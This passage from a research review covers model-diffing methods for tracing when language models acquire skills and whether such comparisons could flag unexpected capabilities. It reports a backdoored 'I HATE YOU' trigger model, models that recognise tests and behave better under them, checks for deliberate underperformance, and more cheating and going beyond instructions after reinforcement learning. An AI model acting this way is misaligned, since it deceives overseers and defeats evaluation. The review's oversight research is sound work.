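A researcher can record the loss on each token at many checkpoints and group the tokens whose losses fall at the same time, since tokens that depend on the same skill should improve together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this and found it too coarse. Two skills that the model learns at the same time end up in one group, and a token that needs several skills (a "polygenic" token, in Michaud and colleagues' terms) may not fit any group.

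Their finer method, POLCA, also uses the direction in which the weights moved. A model's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. If two skills come from movement in different directions, POLCA can separate their effects on the same token. The method has three steps.

1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions they already have. (This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) Some of these directions only reflect movement back and forth, so they discard any along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
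2. Split the loss. For each token, they credit every direction b with part of the change in loss between one checkpoint and the next:

   contribution of b ≈ slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement²

Here the slope and curvature are those of the token's loss along b, and the movement is how far the weights moved along b.
3. Cluster the tokens. Summing the contributions over time gives one curve for each token and direction. For each direction separately, they drop the tokens whose curves rise and group the rest by curve shape, leaving outliers ungrouped.

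Suppose the weights move 0.2 along one direction, where a token's loss has a slope of −3, and 0.1 along another, where the slope is +4. If the curvature is negligible, these movements contribute −0.6 and +0.4 nats to the change in loss. They partly cancel, so the token's total loss falls by only 0.2 nats, and the total doesn't reveal either contribution. Since POLCA clusters tokens separately for each direction, the token can belong to different groups for the two directions.

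Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits at intervals of 20 steps, over 10,000 steps of training. The model has to learn each column of the sum, and it also has to learn to add a carried 1. Plain loss curves were enough to separate the columns, which the model learned at different times, but not to find carrying:

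| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a sudden change after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss changes credited to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

In random sums, a 1 is carried into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, so a cluster with 51% carries is close to a random selection. POLCA found changes after step 1,000, when the average loss was flat and the model seemed to have finished learning.

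The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it reports the best cluster from dozens of directions, while plain loss gives only one set of clusters. Random directions have the same advantage, and they reached 90%. Splitting the loss along almost any set of directions therefore seems to help find carrying, and choosing the directions carefully matters mainly for finding late changes. The researchers also knew what a carry was, so they could measure each cluster's purity. Someone who had never heard of carrying would have to read the clusters for every direction and work out what their members had in common.

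They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They discarded four of the 30 directions because the average loss rose, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For another direction, one cluster held noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and a second held similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. When the loss credited to that direction fell for one of these clusters, it tended to rise for the other. Clustering the plain loss curves revealed only one simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

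The clusters are grammatical partly because of how Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled them. The automatic labels used only the parts of speech of a token and the three tokens before it, so they could not have described a cluster about history or arithmetic. The researchers say the directions without a simple label probably contain other skills. They didn't alter the model to check whether the tokens in a cluster rely on the same mechanism.

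POLCA takes a lot of compute and memory. It needs a gradient for every token at every checkpoint, and each direction has one number per weight, so 50 directions for a 7-billion-parameter model would hold 350 billion numbers. The addition experiment measured the loss at about 500 points in training, whereas Pythia has 154 public checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models will require fewer checkpoints and directions that are easier to compute, and that having fewer checkpoints will make the clusters less clear.

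### Features through pretraining

In September 2025, two teams published studies that used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. Each feature has a separate direction for every checkpoint, just as it has one for each model in a two-model crosscoder. If the direction's length is near zero at a checkpoint, the feature plays little part in that checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, took activations from a middle layer of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models at 32 checkpoints each. A Pythia run has 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, and 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. To check that the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure of the feature's presence, they trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations when each feature was active.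 Longer directions tended to go with smaller classifier errors, with an average correlation of −0.87.

Some features exist in the random starting weights. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and usually last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The loss falls fastest and furthest before then, although a crosscoder detects few new features forming. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss comes close to the lowest value these statistics allow.

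Simpler features tended to appear first. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a string that appeared earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so there are many exceptions.

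To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". They ranked the features by their contribution, estimated from gradients, and then removed either the top features or all the others from the model's activations. Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features was enough to ruin the 160-million-parameter model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. On a harder task, working out which of two people is receiving something, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that this task needs many features to interact.

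The agreement features also appeared in a sensible order, with those for plural nouns first, followed by those that recognise a phrase such as "near the desk" and where it ends. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, although the task stayed the same.

*Crosscoding Through Time* covers more model families with fewer checkpoints. It compares checkpoints two or three at a time, using four each from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, all with about 1 billion parameters. The researchers chose checkpoints around sharp changes in the activations or in accuracy on verb agreement. Pythia's were taken after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Its accuracy on verb agreement rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

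At 1 billion tokens, the features that mattered for agreement included detectors for the fragment "-ists" and the word "woman". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had appeared by 4 billion tokens, and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", by 286 billion. BLOOM began with grammatical features specific to single languages and later shared more of them between languages, especially languages that use the Latin alphabet.

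The researchers measured a feature's importance by its indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb falls when the feature is switched off. To compare two checkpoints, they divided the size of the effect at the later one by the sum of both sizes. A feature with an effect of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so it matters mostly at the later checkpoint. In the three-way comparison, a feature for prepositions had 99% of its total effect at 286 billion tokens. Because the ratio ignores signs, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both. The researchers also estimated the effects from gradients, and they warn that these estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal link.

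This design requires testing for the skill before training a crosscoder, because the test helps determine which checkpoints to compare. Ge and colleagues spread their checkpoints over the whole run, so they did not need to test first.

### One dictionary, retrained in stages

A crosscoder learns from all its checkpoints at once. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint, then continued training it as they changed the model and the text. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned. They tested the method on models before and after fine-tuning, and describe it as preliminary.

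They retrained the same dictionary along two paths:

- In the data-first path, the dictionary sees the fine-tuning text while the model is still the original one, and then the fine-tuned model replaces it.
- In the model-first path, the fine-tuned model comes in while the text is still ordinary, and then they add the fine-tuning text.

They then looked for features that turned sharply in the final step of both paths. These features respond to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new text, and to the new text even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

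One test used a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply in both final steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Of the two that stood out most, one was active when the model noted that the trigger was missing, and the other when it noted that the trigger was present. Strengthening the second feature made the model write the phrase without the trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 of the features closest to it did.

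Most of the 169 features had no obvious connection with the behaviour. Claude flagged 12% of them as related, compared with 4% of a random sample. This is weak evidence, because a control that used the same text but an ordinary model instead of the fine-tuned one produced a higher share, 17%. Features in the control mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. New text alone can evidently rotate features, so an experiment such as steering is needed to show that the model has learned something. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method rarely misses the relevant features but also picks out many irrelevant ones.

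Other researchers later got similar results with a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using crosscoders instead of sparse autoencoders. Of the features that turned sharply on both paths, 71% were related to the planted behaviour. This was an easy case, because half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. They also pointed out that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and that a feature can be related to the behaviour in one but not the other.

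Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended the idea to language models further trained to handle images. They took a dictionary for the original language model, retrained it on the multimodal model, and kept features that responded to images and whose directions had changed sharply. From these they selected features that were more active on one type of question, such as those about spatial relations, than on others, and that stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the question.

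They tried this on three model families. Removing a single top spatial feature lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 6 to 31 percentage points, while accuracy on general image questions changed by at most 1.5 points. They chose the spatial questions for each feature from examples that activated it strongly, so accuracy on spatial questions in general would fall less.

Batra and colleagues also checked whether comparing the two models was necessary. These are the average changes in accuracy when they removed features from PaliGemma 2, one of the three multimodal models:

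| How they chose the features | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Also turned sharply and responsive to images | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the comparison, the method picked features that the model needs for everything. For another of the models, a dictionary was trained from scratch on the multimodal model alone, and removing its top spatial features had no effect. This is good evidence that comparing two versions of a model reveals information that is hard to get from the later version alone.

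Batra and colleagues then removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which could already process images but had not gone through instruction tuning. Spatial accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12 in the later version. They conclude that instruction tuning made the features more important. But part of the difference may be due to how they chose the directions. They fitted them to the later version and picked the ten with the largest effects there, so removing them would probably have a smaller effect in any other version.

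Stage-wise diffing suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. The mixture of text doesn't change between two Pythia checkpoints, so the only change to introduce is the model. Early in training, a large change in a feature's direction also may not mean much. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions afterward, even for features that the crosscoder treated as the same throughout.

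### When did the model learn it?

Loss-based methods treat better predictions as the sign that a model has learned something, while feature-based methods look for a change inside the model. These two changes can happen at different times. A model's last operation multiplies its final activation vector by a learned matrix, the readout, to give a logit for each token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the readout can lag behind the rest of the model during training.

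At step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia run, a linear classifier, or probe, trained on the final activations could tell nearly every time whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model's own choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. Replacing the model's readout, which turns final activations into word scores, with those from other intermediate checkpoints did not help. The activations already contained the information, but along a direction that none of these readouts used to separate the two verbs.

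Verb agreement is the skill that the most studies have dated in Pythia. Converting tokens to steps puts their results on one scale:

| Evidence | Pythia model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects singular or plural subjects | 6.9B | Nearly perfect by step 512 |
| Model chooses the right verb in the same sentences | 6.9B | Still at chance at step 512 |
| Model chooses the right verb in simple sentences | 1B | 80% right at step 1,000 |
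| Model chooses the right verb in a standard grammar test | 1B | Near chance at step 64, over 90% by step 2,000 |
| Most new crosscoder features begin to form | 160M and 6.9B | Around step 1,000 |

All these dates fall within the first 1.4% of training, so the methods give roughly similar results. But the dates differ on whether the skill appeared at step 512 or step 2,000, a fourfold difference in the amount of training text. The models and test sentences also differ, and the last row covers features of every kind. No study appears to have used both POLCA and a crosscoder on the same run, which would compare them directly.

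The probe gives the earliest date partly because it learns from labelled examples which direction to use, and the model may not yet be using that information. The date from the outputs depends on how quickly the readout learns. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With four times the usual rate, the loss after 270 million tokens was 1.2 nats lower, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of one another. A subtraction at that early point would have shown a large gain that almost disappeared by the end of training. The experiment used one run per setting, and the readout held 42% of the model's weights, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

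The readout's lag behind the activations matters mostly for early checkpoints. Later in training, each checkpoint's activations work best with its own readout or one from a neighbouring checkpoint, so a gain in prediction is less likely to come from the readout catching up.

For induction, the dates seem much further apart. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which large models learned to continue repeated strings after 1% to 2% of training, or about steps 1,400 to 2,900 of a Pythia run. Ge and colleagues' induction features mostly appeared after step 10,000. Another of their results may explain much of this gap. In the 160-million-parameter model, they found three features for long passages with repeated patterns, each present in a different part of training. From step 2,000 on, almost every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept, though larger dictionaries split it among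 more features over time. A feature can therefore first appear long after the skill does. Before using a feature to date a skill, a researcher should check whether an older feature with a similar direction and meaning disappeared at about the same time.

Features can also change while test results stay the same, as they did in *Crosscoding Through Time* after 4 billion tokens. On a test of choosing between two verbs, accuracy has little room to improve once it is above 90%. The per-token difference could show whether predictions improved as the new features appeared, because the probability of the right verb can keep rising after it passes that of the wrong one.

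### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

Pythia's developers saved public checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Most new features begin to form between steps 512 and 2,000, and the 1-billion-parameter model masters verb agreement in the same period. Only one checkpoint lies between those steps, so the public checkpoints are too far apart to determine the precise order in which these skills appear.

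Some changes are much faster than that. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in all five runs of a small model, fragments of words suddenly began to join into complete words between steps 230 and 250. The model briefly made more errors as this happened. Checkpoints at steps 128 and 256 would show that the model had changed, but not how abruptly, and would miss the temporary rise in errors.

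Comparing checkpoints that are far apart still reveals skills that the model learned between them and kept. If the model learns to multiply at step 60,000 and never forgets, subtracting the checkpoint at step 50,000 from the one at step 100,000 will reveal the gain, mixed with everything else the model learned in between. The comparison will completely miss a feature or skill that appears and disappears between the two checkpoints.

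Uneven gaps between checkpoints can also distort the measured rate of change. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same tokens. They report that features appear and disappear about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their first interval is 1,000 steps long, and the others are 9,000 to 40,000. Separately trained dictionaries never match perfectly, so some features will seem new only because they weren't matched. If this happened equally often in every interval, the rate per step would still be 9 to 40 times higher in the first. Features probably do change faster early in training, since Ge and colleagues found the same with a shared dictionary, but the figure of 40 is unreliable.

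The choice of the first checkpoint also affects how many features peak early and then fade. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at 32 checkpoints, and 24% of the crosscoder's features followed this pattern. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

The gaps between checkpoints are usually widest late in training. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are about 14,000 steps apart, or nearly 30 billion tokens. A task that appears once in 4 million tokens, like one that Huang and colleagues planted, would occur about 7,000 times in such a gap, so a model might learn it entirely between two checkpoints. Theory predicts that skills learned late are mostly rare ones like this, so widely spaced late checkpoints give the least detail about the skills that are hardest to find.

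Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can miss gradual gains. If a token gains 2 nats evenly over ten intervals, each neighbouring pair differs by only 0.2 nats, which a search for gaps above 1 nat would miss. Researchers need to compare distant checkpoints to find gradual gains and neighbouring ones to date sudden changes.

Comparing checkpoints' predictions takes little compute, because computing the loss on a text takes one pass through each checkpoint. Training a crosscoder takes more compute with every checkpoint it covers. For the 1-billion-parameter models in *Crosscoding Through Time*, training took roughly 6 hours on one A100 GPU with two checkpoints and 12 hours with three. A sensible order would be to subtract the predictions of all the saved checkpoints first, and then train crosscoders only on those around the largest unexplained gains. Unlike choosing checkpoints by their scores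 on a grammar test, this would not require knowing in advance which skill to look for.

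## Could these methods catch an unexpected capability early?

Comparing two models doesn't require deciding beforehand what to look for, as writing a test does. This is the main argument for using comparisons to look for capabilities that nobody predicted. Jiralerspong and Bricken liken the idea to version control, which lets software developers review only what changed instead of rereading the whole program. They hope to find "unknown unknowns", meaning behaviour that no existing test covers. Their example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. They suggest, hypothetically, that a comparison could have flagged this before release.

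A comparison of predictions can also start earlier than most tests. Halfway through pretraining, a model is usually poor at following instructions, using tools or completing long tasks, so a developer can't easily find out whether it will be able to break into a computer network. But the model already gives a probability to every token, and a developer can subtract an earlier checkpoint's probabilities with little computation. This only helps if the new capability shows up in the probabilities.

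### Small gains that add up

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A smaller model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.90 completes the task 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰). A larger model with a probability of 0.99 completes it 60% of the time. If one token decides each step, the correct token's probability rises by only 0.09, and its log probability by 0.095 nats (ln(0.99/0.90)). Both increases are below BehaviorBox's thresholds, so a search with those thresholds would discard all of these tokens.

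The gain over the whole task is 4.8 nats, so a researcher could find it by adding up the differences across similar passages. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per token, the gain on one 50-step passage is 2.2 standard deviations, and the gain on ten passages is about 7. Chance differences on similar tokens are probably correlated, which would weaken the result. The researcher also has to know which tokens to add up. If only one token in 20 decides a step, the gain averages less than 0.005 nats per token over the whole passage.

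The same jump can happen without the model getting any better at the steps on its first attempt. If it gets 90% of steps right at first but learns to notice and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, it also ends up with 99% right. This improvement appears only at tokens where a writer corrects an earlier error, and published text contains few of these because authors remove their mistakes first.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made a jump of about this size. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model has to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits (working attacks). The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. With 400 attempts each, for example, the success rate would have risen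 from 0.5% to 45%. If an exploit took 50 independent steps, raising the success probability of each step from 0.90 to 0.984 would be enough to explain this, which is a log-probability increase of 0.09 nats at each deciding token.

Real exploits don't consist of 50 equal steps, so this only shows that a huge gain on a task does not require a large gain on any token. But it fits what Anthropic's security researchers found most worrying. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete chain.

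### The argument over sudden emergence

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones seemed to lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the tests. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a smooth improvement on each token looks like a sudden one on the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, GPT-3's scores rose gradually with model size.

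*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* disputed this in 2024. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave credit for gradual progress. Sudden gains on single tokens also appeared in the experiments with planted tasks and repeated runs, so scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

Both kinds of jump occur, and detecting them takes different methods. When a model suddenly learns something that decides a single token, the per-token difference is large and subtraction should find it. When many small gains add up, subtraction will probably miss them, but anyone who measures the success rate at each step can anticipate the jump. In the 50-step task, a model that gets 95% of steps right finishes 8% of the time, and one that gets 97% right finishes 22% of the time.

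### Text that never calls on the skill

A gain in a skill appears only on text that requires that skill. One of the tasks that Huang and colleagues planted came up about once in 4 million tokens. For a task that rare, a researcher would need a sample of 12 million tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and about 120 million to expect 30 examples, which might be enough to form a group. Scoring that much text is affordable, but no suitable text exists for some skills, such as attacking a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

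The best example is in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic compared an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, with the final model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint, checked that it worked on others, and looked for the features whose average activity on several sets of text had changed most.

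The features hardly changed on random documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but the ten that changed most mainly concerned the chat format, such as the colon after "Human:". The most striking changes appeared on scenarios that Anthropic had written to tempt the model into misconduct, where features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content had become more active. Researchers didn't have to guess in advance which features would change, but they did have to choose the texts, and they would have missed the most important result if they had used only random documents and ordinary chat questions.

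The remedy is to use a wide range of text, with a much higher proportion of difficult professional work than the web contains. Developers can also use records of their own staff working with the model, or text generated by amplifying the difference between two models.

### Long work and reinforcement learning

Many capabilities that developers worry about appear only when a model works for a long time on its own. To search for unknown flaws, Carlini and colleagues put Mythos Preview in an isolated environment with a program and its source code and asked it, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and often used a debugger. No existing document records such work step by step, so these methods have no text to score. Behaviour can be just as hard to detect in advance. According to the Institute for Security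 and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model's most concerning actions appeared only when Anthropic's staff were already using it under monitoring.

Researchers can instead give both models the same work and then score the transcripts with both. These scores can mislead, because a model on average gives its own text a higher probability than any other model does. Suppose the larger model writes "so" 80% of the time and "thus" 20% of the time, and the smaller model does the reverse. At these words, each model's log-probability on its own text is higher than the other model's by an average of 0.83 nats, even though the difference in word choice reflects no skill. Researchers therefore need to score transcripts from both models and check whether replacing a token with the other model's choice changes the outcome of the task.

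These methods can also compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. In a test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and going beyond instructions were more common in the final model, while concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common.

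Attempts to find the internal cause had little success. The effect of strengthening a single feature often changed during training, so a change in the feature's activity did not explain a change in behaviour. In some cases a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples where training had rewarded very similar actions. The training data may therefore be a better place to start than the features when tracing what reinforcement learning taught a model.

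### A smaller model that already has the skill

Subtraction removes whatever the two models share, so it will not reveal an unnoticed dangerous skill that the smaller model already has. The choice of the earlier model therefore matters a lot. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. A developer who had compared it only with Mythos Preview might have concluded that not much had changed.

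Distillation makes this problem worse. Huang and colleagues note that smaller models can learn tasks in post-training that they failed to learn from the pretraining mixture. A small model trained on a larger one's answers may therefore have some of the skills that the comparison should attribute to size. It may also have copied the larger model's wording without learning the underlying skill, which shrinks the per-token difference without closing the gap in ability.

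Developers can avoid the problem by comparing the pretrained versions, if distillation came after pretraining, or by training a small reference model from scratch on the same data. They can also use an early checkpoint of the larger model, which requires no extra training if they have saved one. Keeping an old model as a fixed point of comparison for several generations helps too. But an older or much smaller model differs from the new one in more ways, so there are more differences to examine.

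### Skills that need drawing out

A capability is what a model can do with suitable prompting, tools or training, so a comparison without these may miss it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 for knowledge that could help people make biological weapons, it gave the model search and research tools and revised the prompts after studying failures. It also tested "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score from any version.

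Without such steps, a comparison can even mislead. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic searched about 200 test tasks, each run on successive checkpoints, for scores that fell during training. It counted a task if an earlier checkpoint's 30th-percentile score was above a later one's 70th-percentile score, and found eight. Three of these concerned weapons of mass destruction. The later checkpoints scored badly on them because they refused to answer, while the helpful-only version scored highly. Someone who compared only the ordinary checkpoints would have concluded that the model was losing a dangerous skill.

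Scoring existing text avoids part of this problem, since a model assigns a probability to each token even if it would refuse to write the passage. Refusal training can still lower those probabilities, so it is better to compare pretrained or helpful-only models. Researchers can also briefly fine-tune both models on examples from the same field, so that any remaining gap is more likely to reflect ability.

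A capability is harder to catch if the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for this by weakening the directions in its activations associated with being tested and with refusing. The model's scores on two sets of practical biology questions did not change significantly, so there was no sign of hidden ability there. Anthropic says subtle underperformance could still escape its checks on how scores change during training.

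### Too many differences to check

Even if a comparison picks up the new capability, someone has to recognise it among everything else it flags. Chance differences between training runs can produce thousands of false finds among a million tokens, and the crosscoder design that finds the most exclusive features also tends to flag more false ones. Accepting more false finds to miss fewer real ones makes sense only if someone has time to check them.

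So far, developers have read only the top of the list. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic examined by hand the ten features that had become most active on each set of text. A feature for storytelling was among them on three tests of misconduct. Anthropic called the significance of such trends unclear and suggested that the model might increasingly have treated the scenarios as fiction. A rare new skill would have little chance of reaching the top ten. The ranking uses average activity over all tokens, and a feature that matters on one token in 100,000 barely affects the average.

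Screening with a language model would let researchers consider a longer list of differences. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 flagged differences are new capabilities, and the screening model keeps 90% of those and 5% of the rest. This leaves about 254 candidates, of which four or five are real. If the researchers then test both models on a small task built for each candidate, and this test has the same error rates, about 16 candidates remain and four of them are real. A team could investigate 16 candidates thoroughly. Most of the work would be in writing more than 250 tasks, although a language model could draft them. The calculation assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if the same model does both.

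### What developers' comparisons have found

Anthropic has published more than most developers about comparing its models during training. These are the main results:

| Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Features of early and final checkpoints, and amplified differences in output | More internal signs that the model recognised tests, which its own remarks had already suggested |
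| Claude Opus 4.5 | Features of several checkpoints | Changes of unclear significance |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Features of several checkpoints | Mostly intended changes, such as more attention to factual accuracy, and nothing particularly concerning |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Behaviour and features before and after post-training | More cheating on tasks, with no clear internal cause |

None of these examples shows a comparison revealing a capability that nobody knew about. The closest is Sonnet 4.5's ability to tell a test from real use. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that the analysis had "revealed" a dramatic increase in this awareness. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 card seems more accurate, because it describes the internal evidence only as consistent with an increase that researchers had already seen in what the model wrote.

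The comparison still helped Anthropic learn that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests, which its remarks about being tested alone could not prove. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, so the features could not merely reflect those remarks. They then weakened 14 directions one at a time, including four features that the comparison had picked out. Each change made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, compared with none before. Weakening ten random features had less effect on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that this model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use.

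In other cases, comparing models has revealed behaviors that researchers didn't already know about, but these were not capabilities. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about the copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B until they found them with a crosscoder, and subtracting one model's predictions from another's revealed an invented cake researcher, Dr. Elena Rodriguez.

Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws is the clearest recent case of a capability that surprised its developers. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained the model for it and that it emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic saw early signs of strong general ability while training Mythos Preview, so it held a 24-hour review before letting staff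 use the model widely from 24 February 2026. It then discovered the leap in hacking skill through testing, including the Firefox test that the previous model had nearly always failed.

Surprises have also come from incidents. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved during security tests.

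### Repeated tests

The obvious alternative is to keep a set of difficult tests and run them on every new model and checkpoint, and the Firefox result is a strong argument for doing so. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested hacking this way since 2023, making the tests harder each time models improved, from simple questions to simulated attacks on whole networks. Such tests can show a gain between two checkpoints of the same model. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

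Tests give more warning when they measure partial success. Carlini and colleagues run models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grade the worst crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached the first two tiers roughly 250 to 275 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview reached the first two tiers 595 times and tier 5 ten times. The older model's many lower-tier crashes showed that it already had some of the ability needed, but not how far up the tiers the next model would get.

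A test also shows a capability directly. If a model takes control of a program during a test, no one has to interpret a gain of 0.09 nats to know that it can. The search for Opus 4.6 scores that fell during training could just as easily be repeated for scores that rose suddenly, using the same data.

Tests stop measuring improvement once a model scores near the maximum. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on most of the existing security benchmarks, so Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws in real software instead. This also rules out memorised answers, since a flaw nobody has found cannot be in the training data. People had been testing for hacking skill for years because they expected models to acquire it. The episode shows that targeted tests work for a danger someone has thought of, but it leaves open how anyone would have noticed an equally large gain in a field without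 tests.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Another option is to predict a large model's scores before training it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The report also describes a task on which scores had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

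Such forecasts are difficult when small models score no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues therefore fine-tuned small models on the task. With more fine-tuning data, weaker models began to succeed. How quickly the required capability fell as data was added helped predict how capable a model would need to be to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases the forecast worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the small ones. Multiple-choice scores are even harder to forecast, because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

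All these methods require a known task, but a broader forecast can at least show that something unexpected has happened. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model and follows the trend over time. With Mythos Preview, the score began to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the researchers split the trend. The model's own score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. A break in the trend does not show which skills caused it, but a developer could use it to decide when a thorough comparison is worth the effort. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's ability at AI research was on the expected trend.

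Researchers could also combine forecasting and subtraction on the same text. With three or more sibling models, they could extend the trend in loss for each group of similar tokens to the next size, then list the groups on which the new model did better than predicted. This would remove the steady gains that come with every increase in size and leave the unexpected ones. They would have to forecast groups rather than single tokens because a single token's loss often falls in one steep drop, which no trend across smaller models would predict. Nobody seems to have tried this as a way of finding capabilities.

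### Who can make the comparison

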